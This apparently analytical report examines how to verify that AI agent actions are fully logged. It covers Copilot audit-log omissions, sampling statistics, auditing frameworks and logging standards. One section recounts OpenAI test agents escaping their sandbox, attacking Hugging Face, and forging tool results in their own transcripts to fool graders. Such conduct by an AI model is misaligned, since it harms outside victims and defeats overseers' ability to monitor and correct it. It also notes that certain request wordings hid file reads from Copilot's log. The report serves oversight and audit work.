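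Microsoft fixed all four gaps, and Datadog confirmed the fix in October. In November two of the four types failed again, and by January one of these was appearing only some of the time. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem. A successful test of a cloud service can therefore go out of date within weeks, and the customer may not know that anything has changed. Datadog had also reported a fifth discrepancy. Microsoft replied that the log was working as intended and changed the documentation instead.

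### How many actions to test

Suppose the log omits a fraction p of actions, and each omission is independent of the others. The chance that n test actions all appear is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Test actions, all logged | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
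| 299 | 0.997% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

To support a claim that the log misses under 5 per cent of actions, at least 59 successful actions must all appear in it. A claim of under 1 per cent needs at least 299. If the log missed 5 per cent of actions, all 59 would appear slightly less than 5 per cent of the time.

If one of the 59 actions is missing, the bound rises to about 7.8 per cent. A reviewer who planned to allow for one omission would need 93 actions to support "under 5 per cent". A missing action also gives the reviewer a specific failure to investigate, which may be more useful than the percentage.

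The bound holds only if the test actions are drawn in the same way as the real ones. If employees mostly use the assistant on spreadsheets and the reviewer tests it only on text documents, the result applies only to text documents. Failures also tend to cluster, for instance during an outage, so 299 actions on one quiet afternoon give little evidence about a busy week.

The system must also treat test actions like real ones. A new test account may have different settings or a different software version from an employee's account. Such a difference might explain why Datadog and Microsoft got different results, though neither has established the cause. Auditors who use an integrated test facility similarly worry that staff may recognise the fictional customer and take extra care with its orders.

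### How 299 ordinary requests could miss the fault

The Copilot fault depended on the wording of the request, so a reviewer could have run a large test without ever triggering it. Suppose 2 per cent of employees' requests were worded in a way that stopped Copilot from logging the file. The reviewer tests 299 plain requests for summaries, and the file appears in the log every time. The formula gives a miss rate of under 1 per cent, but the true rate is 2 per cent. Testing ten thousand plain requests would give an even lower bound, which would also be wrong.

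Drawing the test requests at random from employees' real ones would fix this. The chance that none of the 299 had the wrong wording would be 0.98²⁹⁹, or about 0.2 per cent. With only 59 requests, it would be 30 per cent. The reviewer would need access to what employees had typed, and employees may reasonably object to that.

Even a random sample offers little protection against someone who exploits the fault deliberately. If the wording occurred by accident in one request in 10,000, a random sample of 299 would miss it 97 per cent of the time. The claim that the log misses under 1 per cent would be correct across all requests, but an employee who knew the wording could hide every file they used.

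The reviewer therefore also needs to try unusual requests, varying the wording, the type of file, the application and the form of the answer. A separate bound of 5 per cent for each of ten kinds of request would take 590 actions. But Korman found that Copilot would leave the file out of the log when he asked it to, so a few requests of the right kind would have been enough to expose this fault. Trying 299 different requests would be more likely to find faults like it than trying 299 similar ones. The reviewer could still fail to think of the right kind, just as a reviewer of a gateway could overlook a route.

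A separate record of file reads would let the reviewer look for omissions without guessing what triggers them. Microsoft's log has a type of entry for files an employee opens directly, but by design the log records a read through Copilot only as a Copilot interaction. Korman agrees with that design because the employee didn't open the file. With this design, though, the reviewer can't use the direct-access entries to find a file missing from Copilot's entry.

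Administrators can also get details of Copilot conversations from the compliance records in employees' mailboxes and from a Microsoft interface for retrieving past interactions. Office 365 for IT Pros checked the compliance records after the fix and found that they included the files Copilot had consulted, apparently because Microsoft had changed what it stores there. It isn't clear whether either source named such files before the fix. Microsoft produces these records as well as the audit log, so a fault in how Copilot reports the files it reads could affect all of them.

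## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face had its own records, whereas Microsoft's customers had only Microsoft's records of what Copilot had read. OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done until it compared evidence with Hugging Face on 20 July.

OpenAI had been testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents got out of the test environment through flaws in Artifactory, a software package store that OpenAI ran for them, and used exposed passwords and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. An auditor would be more interested in which of their actions OpenAI had failed to log, and which it had logged without anyone reading the entries or acting on them.

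### Who held which record

OpenAI's agent logs, which it calls transcripts, contain each agent's actions and reasoning. Artifactory kept the files and folder names that agents wrote there, some of which were messages to other agents. OpenAI's security tools also produced alerts. Hugging Face had its own platform's logs and later recovered more from a cloud sandbox that the agents had taken over. A customer was renting that sandbox from Modal, a cloud computing company.

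This timeline combines OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event | Who held a record |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to Artifactory, the earliest case OpenAI has confirmed | OpenAI |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message there, asking for a missing file | OpenAI |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet and create files on Hugging Face's platform | OpenAI and, on its platform, Hugging Face |
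| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents' messages, but the test continues | OpenAI |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of Artifactory, and shut it down | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents start exchanging messages in the rebuilt Artifactory | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI, Hugging Face and the sandbox |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who ran the agents | Hugging Face; OpenAI has not made the connection |
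| 19 July | An alert about Artifactory prompts OpenAI to investigate its agents | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies match their evidence | Both |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' involvement | Both |

OpenAI held a record at every stage of the agents' activity. Until the attack, Hugging Face had at most the traces the agents left on its platform in May.

### Matching the two sides' evidence

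Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own detection system, which uses a language model to pick out suspicious patterns in security data. The company's disclosure on 16 July described more than 17,000 recorded events and an autonomous system of agents, but Hugging Face could not identify the model or the operator. The disclosure included no account names or network addresses that other companies could have looked up in their own logs.

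OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. The alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity in Artifactory, and at first nothing connected it with Hugging Face.

The connection came from files the agents had stored in an account on an outside storage service. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among these files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two while responding to the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory.

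These details linked the records in the way a routed order ID links the records of two brokers. The passwords alone were weaker evidence, because two unrelated attackers could have obtained the same ones. The storage account and network name made that explanation much less likely.

Hugging Face had said publicly that the attacker seemed to be using software for security research, and OpenAI had been running security tests with agents that same week, but the comparison began only when the agents set off OpenAI's own alert on 19 July. Without that alert, the two companies might have taken longer to realise that they were investigating the same incident.

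Hugging Face later published a fuller reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs from the sandbox and matched them with its own platform's logs. The count is a minimum because it includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, and some of the agents' requests took other routes.

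Hugging Face's evidence showed what the agents did more clearly than why they did it. The company inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tests. Investigators who later read the agents' reasoning concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the tests were scored.

### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June one of OpenAI's monitoring tools detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. In late May, an internal team had already noticed messages between agents, as well as internet access that the rules didn't allow.

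OpenAI had recorded the warning signs, and some of its employees had read them. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand the importance of the agents' messages when staff dealt with the Artifactory takeover on 5 and 6 July. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents set up a new board the next day.

Apparently, no one read most of the transcripts. OpenAI had been monitoring its models' reasoning, but had concentrated on its employees' coding agents rather than on research tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, but it still supports the view that the transcripts contained enough evidence to raise the alarm.

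If an action is missing from a log, the operator has to change what the log records, for example by adding a gateway. If the action was logged but nobody read the entry, another gateway would produce more unread entries. The operator needs reviewers, alerts that reach the right people and someone with the authority to stop the agents. A complete log would not have changed the decision on 27 June.

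Hugging Face could not tell from its own evidence which of these failures had occurred, because an intruder's actions would look the same on its platform whether OpenAI had never logged them or had logged them but not checked the logs. Only a search of OpenAI's transcripts could show which had happened.

### A scope set by the company under review

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine those transcripts: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits and published their findings on 26 August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They took no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 in computing credits for their analysis.

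They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI chose the period under investigation. It said it chose 26 June as the start because agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. These limits are sensible for a study of one attack, but they exclude the messages of May and the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also had no mandate to establish whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone else, or whether OpenAI had handled the alerts well.

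Suppose the wholesaler let its auditor examine only December's sales. The auditor might do excellent work on them and still have no basis for an opinion on the whole year. When a client imposes such a limit, the auditor has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Wijk and colleagues do something similar by stating what they could not examine.

Even within the agreed period, they relied on OpenAI for data and could not search its systems themselves. They could ask for more data, and OpenAI gave them a lot of it. Nearly all the transcripts they saw dated from 7 July or later. They saw one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, and none of the messages on the board from that period. OpenAI attested that they were missing no critical steps from those days.

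In an audit, that assurance would be a written representation from management. It may well be true, but the investigators had no way to test it. Willison (2026), citing a talk OpenAI gave in August, writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company deleted the early messages after the outage. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it preserved the old Artifactory's storage. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI started the new version empty and kept a copy of the old one. In that case, an outside investigator could still examine the early messages.

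OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings. The investigators say nothing it removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

Another problem of independence is that the investigators relied on one of the two models involved in the attack, much as an auditor might rely on the client's bookkeeper. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), so the investigators had this model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. It accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They checked samples of its work by hand.

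### Tracing messages to transcripts

The message board gave the investigators a good way to test whether they had all the relevant transcripts. It was a related population, because an agent whose transcript was missing could still have left messages there.

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI searched again and found six.

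OpenAI then ran a larger version of the test. It drew 2,000 messages, picked out about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced a quarter of them to the 285 transcripts. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated coverage at roughly 30 per cent. The first set therefore lacked most of the activity that the investigators wanted to study, and they could not have discovered this by reading those 285 transcripts more carefully.

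After the first visit, the investigators had proposed a broader collection but offered to continue with the existing one if they could describe its limits. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing one because collecting more data would take substantial time. After the tests exposed the gap, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's address. It found 1,196, which brought the total to about 1,300 without duplicates.

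| | First two visits | Third visit |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 285 | About 1,300 |
| OpenAI's search | Signs of the intrusion | The message board's address, added to the earlier set |
| Activity tested | The attack on Hugging Face | All use of the main board |
| Estimated coverage | Roughly 30% | A bit over 90% |

The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the improvement is too large for that to explain.

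For the final test, the investigators drew 100 new messages. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them, identified the likely author of six more, and could not trace the last one. With a sample of this size, the transcripts could contain as little as about 87 per cent of the activity, at 95 per cent confidence.

This is the clearest case of tracing in the incident, and it changed the result. It was less independent than an audit test that starts from a bank's records, because OpenAI also supplied the contents of the board. The company copied them on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but found no successful attempt. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board much, but could not rule it out.

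The test also could not reveal an agent that took part in the attack without posting on the main board. Agents exchanged some messages elsewhere in Artifactory and through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages in Artifactory, but the investigators did not check this figure carefully.

### Gaps and false entries

Some transcripts were incomplete because the system had reset an agent's container, the isolated environment in which it ran. A reset erased recent entries from the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. In two of the 100 sampled cases, an agent found its own messages there and did not remember sending them. The investigators estimated that resets had erased the record of 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after finding the board. Other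 transcripts ended too early, and nobody established why.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent saw the time, for instance in a reply from a website. In a test on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates are usually precise enough to put events in order, but an error of hours could match an agent's action with the wrong event in Hugging Face's logs.

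The agents shared one password for Artifactory, and any agent could post under another's name, which made it harder to establish who had done what. On 13 July one agent admitted to impersonating another by accident, and some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. The investigators had most of the transcripts, so they could usually work out the author from the actions themselves. They would have had only the names that agents chose to use if they had relied on the board alone.

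Some agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. They wrongly believed that an automatic grader would read the transcripts to check for cheating. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain a false tool result, similar to the faked test results in Dai and colleagues' experiment. The false results the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to detect. The investigators found no case where an agent had erased or rewritten earlier entries.

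The two reports published on 26 August seem to conflict about this tampering. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The graders and monitors may use a different record, but neither report explains the difference. Wijk and colleagues' finding deserves more weight because they counted the transcripts and described specific examples. If OpenAI has a cleaner record, an outsider could compare it with the 96 transcripts to see how much the agents had changed them.

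### What the victim could not have known

Hugging Face's evidence showed that OpenAI's knowledge of its agents was incomplete. Once OpenAI knew where to look, it found most of the activity in its own transcripts. The main failure was therefore in reading and responding to records, though the transcripts also had a smaller number of gaps.

But an outside discovery like this doesn't reveal how many other incidents there have been, even for the same victim. Agents had already used Hugging Face's platform without permission on 26 May, when they created a private dataset and a small program for relaying web requests. Neither Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July nor the summary of its later reconstruction mentions this. OpenAI includes it in its own report and says it has no evidence of a link with the July attack.

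OpenAI also found earlier activity as it examined more of its records. Willison's timeline, drawn from the talk in early August, dates an agent's first write to Artifactory to 8 May. OpenAI's report, published three weeks after the talk, gave 20 April as the earliest confirmed date.

Hugging Face was also unusually likely to notice an intruder. It had a detection system, staff who could investigate and many suspicious events to find. A small company might not notice an agent that used a leaked password once and copied a file. Like the review of later effects, discovery by a victim depends on the agent leaving a trace that somebody has a reason to investigate. The number of incidents that victims report is therefore only a minimum for the number that occurred.

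A developer can look for other incidents by searching its own transcripts. OpenAI says it has reviewed millions of runs since July, looking for behaviour like that in the attack. Such a search could find incidents that no victim noticed, but only where OpenAI kept a transcript and looked for the right behaviour. Before relying on the result, an outsider would have to establish which runs OpenAI had left out.

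## What would prove that every action is logged

As with OpenAI's review of its runs, an outsider can't check the claim "every action is logged" without knowing which actions it covers and which records to use. Zhao proposes settling such details before anyone looks at the evidence, and calls a claim about an agent auditable if it specifies:

- the policy the agent must follow, and its version
- the actions and the period covered
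- the records needed to check the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test before the auditor opens any logs. The list adapts ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking statements other than financial accounts. Before accepting work under this standard, practitioners have to check whether suitable criteria exist and whether they can get the evidence.

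### A claim about one month's email

In Zhao's hypothetical case, a firm's agent reads a folder of documents, summarises them and emails documents to people. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". That claim doesn't specify a policy, period or record, so Zhao rewrites it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7.

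Under P-7, each of these emails needs a grant, a permission from the firm's authorization server. The grant names the recipient and includes a fingerprint of the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email is sent. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient. Zhao prefers this because approving every action separately may lead people to trust the system and stop checking.

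The new claim is easier to check than the firm's statement, but weaker. It leaves out emails without attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential document into the body of an email to a journalist and the claim would still be true. A firm that advertises a good verdict should therefore publish the exact claim the auditor checked.

The auditor has three records:

| Record | Writer | Contents |
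|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The agent | Emails it sent, with recipients, attachment fingerprints and any grants |
| Grant log | The authorization server | Grants, and who approved them |
| Delivery log | The mail gateway | Deliveries, with recipients and attachment fingerprints |

There are three possible verdicts:

- SUPPORTED means that the auditor has evidence that the records captured every email covered by the claim, and that each one met the policy.
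- CONTRADICTED means that the records establish that at least one of these emails broke the policy. If the breach is a missing grant, the grant log must be complete for the relevant period.
- UNDECIDABLE means that the records don't establish either, and the auditor names the record that would have settled the question.

The agent's settings alone wouldn't settle whether the claim is true. They include an approval step and let the agent email any address, but they don't show what it sent in March.

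The first email, tx-19, met the policy. The authorization server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11 on 4 March, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later. The recipient and the fingerprint match in all three records. This supports the claim for this email but not for the whole month.

On 6 March the agent sent email tx-23 to a press address, and the gateway recorded the delivery. The agent's log has a confirmation from the chat window under a user's account, but neither that log nor the grant log, which Zhao assumes is complete for the period, has a grant for the email. The user may well have intended to send it, but nobody approved it in the way P-7 requires. The email therefore broke the policy, and the verdict on the March claim is CONTRADICTED.

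A third email, tx-31, has no grant in the agent's log either, but the firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour when it moved its files to new storage. The grant may have existed, so the verdict on this email is UNDECIDABLE.

These rules could reward a firm for losing records. If the grant log for 6 March had disappeared as well, the verdict on tx-23 would have been UNDECIDABLE instead of CONTRADICTED. Zhao wants auditors to report a lost log as a separate failing. Buyers should also treat UNDECIDABLE as a failure to support the claim, just as a company doesn't get a clean audit opinion when its auditor can't obtain the evidence.

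### The fourth email

The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It records three external emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The server has no grant matching the fourth email.

This looks like a second breach of P-7 and a gap in the agent's log, but it may be neither, because people at the firm can use the same account.

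| What may have happened | "A person approved every email the agent sent" | "The agent's log has every email the agent sent" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent it by a route that its log doesn't cover | False | False |
| The agent sent it and the log dropped the entry | False | False |
| A person sent it from the agent's account | Not affected | Not affected |

The gateway's log fits all three explanations, so the verdict on the fourth email is UNDECIDABLE for both claims. The auditor needs a record of which program connected to the gateway. If the agent connected, the email had no approval and the agent's log left it out. If an employee's mail program connected, neither claim covers the email. The firm could have avoided the question by giving the agent an account that nobody else could use.

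One of the two claims can also be true and the other false for the same email. For example, the agent sent email tx-23 without a grant but logged it correctly.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that the agent's log cannot by itself support the claim that every action is logged. In history H₁, the agent sends emails a and b, both with grants. In history H₂, it also sends email c without a grant, but its log leaves c out, so the logs from the two histories are identical.

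| History | Emails sent | Agent's log | Every email approved? | Every email logged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | a, b | a, b | Yes | Yes |
| H₂ | a, b, c | a, b | No | No |

Let R(H) be the records that the auditor reads in history H, and let f be the rule that turns records into a verdict. A rule is sound if it returns SUPPORTED only when the claim is true and CONTRADICTED only when it is false. The auditor reads the same log in both histories, so the rule must give the same verdict in both:

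R(H₁) = R(H₂), so f(R(H₁)) = f(R(H₂))

SUPPORTED would be wrong in H₂, and CONTRADICTED would be wrong in H₁. A sound rule therefore has to return UNDECIDABLE.

Whatever log the agent's team hands over, the agent could have sent one more email that broke the policy and never reached the log, and the log would be the same. A sound rule that reads only that team's records can therefore never return SUPPORTED.

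Signatures and hash chains don't change this. The signature and the last fingerprint in the chain are both calculated from the log's entries. Those entries are the same in H₁ and H₂, so the signature and fingerprint are the same too and can't help the auditor distinguish the two histories. In the Hearsay experiment, all 28 logs that Aider had falsified likewise passed hash-chain verification.

A checkpoint, meaning a copy of h(L) that an outsider keeps, protects against the team rewriting the whole log after an incident, calculating a new chain and signing it again. The firm in the case has no checkpoint, so even its three logged emails have weaker protection than the successful verification suggests. But a checkpoint also depends only on L, so it can't reveal an email that was never logged.

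The gateway's log contains emails a and b in H₁ and emails a, b and c in H₂, so it distinguishes the two histories. If the gateway identifies the agent as the sender of c, and the complete grant log has no grant for c, the verdict is CONTRADICTED.

But the same argument applies to the gateway. In a third history, H₃, the agent opens a webmail page in a browser and sends c from there. The agent's log and the gateway's log then both contain only a and b, as in H₁, so the auditor's result is again UNDECIDABLE. Zhao's case assumes that every external email must pass through the gateway. In a real firm, the auditor would have to test that assumption by trying every known route out. Zhao writes that even after reconciling the two logs in both directions, an auditor cannot tell whether an action bypassed every recorded path.

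### Why refuting the claim is easier

Suppose the gateway delivered 400 of the agent's emails in March. If even one had no grant, the claim is false. To support the claim, the auditor has to match all 400 to grants and show that there were no others.

To refute the claim, the auditor still has to know that the grant log is complete, but only for the period when somebody could have approved that one email. If the server numbers its grants in order, the auditor can look for missing numbers, as with the museum's tickets.

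Zhao's standard for support is stricter than the one auditors usually apply. A sound rule must never be wrong, so it can't return SUPPORTED if there is any possible history, however unlikely, in which an action went unlogged. Financial auditors accept a small risk of error when they sample, and they ignore errors too small to be material. Zhao deliberately leaves out both sampling and materiality. If 299 randomly chosen actions all appear in a log, there is good evidence that the log misses less than 1 per cent of actions, but a sound rule still couldn't return SUPPORTED. That evidence might be enough for an agent that sorts routine invoices, but even one unlogged email could be unacceptable if the agent can send confidential documents to the press.

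The proof also allows tests of controls. Support requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded breach, and Zhao describes an independent record as one way to provide it. A firm might also show that the agent cannot send an email without first creating a log entry.

### Testing the assumptions

The proofs assume that the independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them and that the audited party can't alter those records. Zhao defines the audited party as the agent and the team that runs it, so the gateway and the authorization server, which other teams run, count as independent.

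That would not satisfy an auditor of the firm, because all three records come from the firm itself. If the firm's managers wanted to hide an email, they could tell the IT department to delete the record of its delivery. When the whole firm is being audited, none of the three records is independent, so by Zhao's own proof they cannot support the claim. The method is therefore better suited to a firm checking one of its teams than to a customer checking the firm. A customer would want a record from an outside mail provider.

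Another assumption is that an approval recorded under a signed-in account came from the account's holder. Some agents work in a browser where the user is already signed in. Such an agent might be able to open the approval page and approve its own grant, and the server would record this as the user's decision. P-7 excludes grants that an agent obtains on its own behalf, but the auditor could not recognise this one from the server's log.

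The model also assumes that the audited party may leave actions out but never invents them. Real logs can break this assumption, as when some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack put false tool results in their own transcripts. The impossibility proof still holds, because H₂ is still possible when agents can also invent entries. But the verdict on tx-23 becomes less secure, because the gateway shows only that the email came from the shared account, and only the agent's own entry identifies the agent as the sender. If that entry could be false, the auditor would need the same record of the connecting program as for the fourth email.

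The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A firm with an independent gateway and separately recorded approvals still cannot support its claim that every action is logged if the agent might have a route around the gateway.

Nobody has tested the method in the field. Zhao wrote the records for the case and ran no agent. In the proposed test, researchers would plant known breaches in a complete set of records, then delete some fields and entries and re-sign the shortened logs. They would count correct verdicts and false accusations, and time each check. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what decision records must preserve, already relies on the impossibility result. That is reasonable because the result is a proof, but the proof doesn't show how often real firms would have the records needed to reach any verdict other than UNDECIDABLE.

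### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires every high-risk system to be capable of logging events automatically for as long as it exists. Its stated purpose is to make a system's operation traceable. It requires the ability to keep a log but, as Zhao points out, doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A firm could comply and still have only the agent's own account of what it sent.

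The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed it, along with most other duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The firm's email agent might never come under the rule, because an agent is high-risk only if its use or the product it belongs to is high-risk.

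Two more detailed standards are on the way. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, described both in June as serving Article 12.

The international standard is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. ISO lists it as under publication, in final production steps that take up to seven weeks. It will describe common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events.

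The European one, prEN 18229-1, is the logging part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from CEN, the European Committee for Standardization. CEN sent the draft to its members for comment on 28 May, and Zhao found it listed as under approval at the end of September. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it will contain requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service.

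Neither public summary mentions a second record or a search for missing entries. The full standards may include them, but a buyer shouldn't assume they do just because the title contains the word "logging".

### What the internet drafts require

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways for agents to prove their identity and obtain permissions. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, adopted the draft. In September, a version called AIMS (AI Identity Management System) replaced it. AIMS is a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

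AIMS has seven minimum fields for each audit record. In the July version from the IETF (2026), they are:

1. the agent's identity
2. the user or system it acts for
3. the tool or resource
4. the action requested, and whether the system authorised it
5. the time and an identifier for matching records
6. any risk assessment that influenced the decision
7. any later withdrawal of permission, and its cause

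The listed fields don't include an email's recipient. Zhao criticises this because a record could contain all of them and still not show whether a document went to the firm's lawyer or to a newspaper.

The draft also requires records to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes would be detectable. The records are meant to let operators reconstruct what an agent did, but the draft defines the audit log as a record of authorisation decisions and what followed from them. An agent that sends an email without asking for authorisation produces no decision to record. The draft recommends comparing events across agents, tools and services to detect misuse. An operator could use the same comparison to look for missing entries, but the draft doesn't require or recommend this.

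*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual submission without the backing of an IETF working group, specifies twelve mandatory fields and a hash chain, with optional signatures. Under a rule added in the August revision, an agent with little or no verified identity may write its own log, but a separate component should write the log for an agent whose identity a recognised authority has signed. Sharif acknowledges that an agent recording itself could leave out actions without anyone noticing.

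This rule improves on self-recording, but it still allows a single record. If a gateway writes the log instead of the agent, the log is more trustworthy, but the operator has no second record to check it against. Sharif argues that an independent component has no incentive to omit anything. That isn't necessarily true of a gateway that belongs to the operator, and it can also miss actions by accident.

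The draft's procedure for verifying a log has seven steps, including checks on the fingerprints, the signatures and the order of the timestamps. All seven start from records in the log, so the log would pass even if the agent had never recorded email c.

A privacy rule in the draft would also make tracing harder. It bars the log from containing the text an agent sends to a tool and allows only a fingerprint of it. An auditor who found a delivery in the gateway's log would need the exact text of the agent's request to calculate a matching fingerprint. The operator may keep that text in a separate system, in which case the auditor would need access to that system too.

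The draft is an unreliable legal guide for companies. The revision dated 19 August 2026 still gives that month as the start date for the AI Act's logging rule, and it describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the lifecycle of AI systems.

Another IETF draft comes closer to requiring a second writer, because it would have every participant in an agent's work write its own audit records. The agent and the tool server would then each have a record of the same request, much as two brokers do under the Consolidated Audit Trail. Logging by an independent third party would be optional.

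### The case for a signed log

A firm could reasonably argue that a signed log is enough. Software usually writes an entry within moments of an action, before anyone knows that the action will cause trouble. The temptation to falsify the log comes later, after an incident. If an outsider has been receiving checkpoints all along, no one can then change the entries without detection. Signing is also much cheaper than running a second recording system.

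*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a system that creates two records. Before a request goes out, the system would create a signed record tied to the exact request it authorised. The second record would be tied to the request it recorded as sent. This would fix part of the problem with tx-23, because the approval would apply to one recipient and one attachment, not just to a click in a chat window. Munoz says such records can satisfy the minimum audit requirements in the draft that became AIMS.

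That may be right, but those requirements don't include a search for missing records. The argument for signing also assumes that omissions come from people who want to hide something. SWE-agent dropped tool calls because it couldn't process them, and Copilot left out file names because of a fault. Signing the logs would not have filled either gap. Signing is good protection against later editing, and it makes the entries more useful when an auditor compares them with another record.

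Zhao wants standards to require a second record of every class of consequential action, written by a named writer other than the agent and regularly reconciled with the first. The second record should hold only the fields needed to reach a verdict, because it creates another copy of information about people. Until standards require this, a buyer who hears that a supplier's logs are tamper-proof can ask which record the agent does not write.

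### The auditor's duty to test

Financial auditing has the kind of rule that Article 12 and the IETF drafts lack. Under paragraph .10 of the PCAOB's AS 1105, an auditor who uses information produced by the company must test either its accuracy and completeness or the controls over both. The auditor must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

| Rule | Recording | Integrity | Test for missing entries |
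|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | System must be able to log events | Not mentioned | None |
| AIMS draft | Seven minimum fields | Tamper-evident records | None |
| *Agent Audit Trail* draft | Twelve mandatory fields | Hash chain, optional signatures | None |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Requirements for logging events | Not in the public summary | Not in the public summary |
| prEN 18229-1 | Requirements for logging | Not in the public summary | Not in the public summary |
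| AS 1105, paragraph .10 | None | Test accuracy, or the controls over it | Test completeness, or the controls over it |

Paragraph .10 applies to the person relying on the record, while the AI rules apply mainly to the people who build or run the system. An operator can follow a logging standard in good faith without discovering that its log is incomplete. An auditor who has to test the log before using it has a reason to look for what is missing, and can't skip the test by having managers sign a statement that the log is complete.

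Auditors are required to do this test, but they don't always do it well. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) lists it among the common areas of deficiency in inspections from 2021 and 2022.

Paragraph .10 could apply to some agent logs before Article 12 does. Suppose a US public company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and the auditor wants to use the agent's log as evidence of those payments. Because the company produced the log, the auditor would have to test whether it was complete, for instance by tracing payments from the bank's records to the agent's entries. The auditor could instead test the controls, such as a rule that the bank accepts payment instructions only from a gateway that logs them. But this duty covers only logs that the auditor uses as evidence about the accounts, so it would not normally lead anyone to check whether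 the same agent had emailed a confidential document to the press.

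## Which accounting tests carry over and which fail

Most accounting tests have a workable counterpart for agents, but each counterpart depends on evidence from outside the agent's log and misses certain omissions.

| Accounting test | Agent counterpart | Outside evidence it needs | Omissions it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for unrecorded liabilities | Review of later effects | Files, accounts, scheduled jobs and bills that exist after the run | Reads, and changes that someone undid before the review |
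| Letters to suppliers and banks | Requests to tool owners and model providers | Their own records, sent straight to the reviewer | Actions involving parties the reviewer doesn't know about, and calls nobody kept |
| Prenumbered tickets | A gateway that numbers every action | The last number, from a source outside the log | Actions that bypass the gateway |
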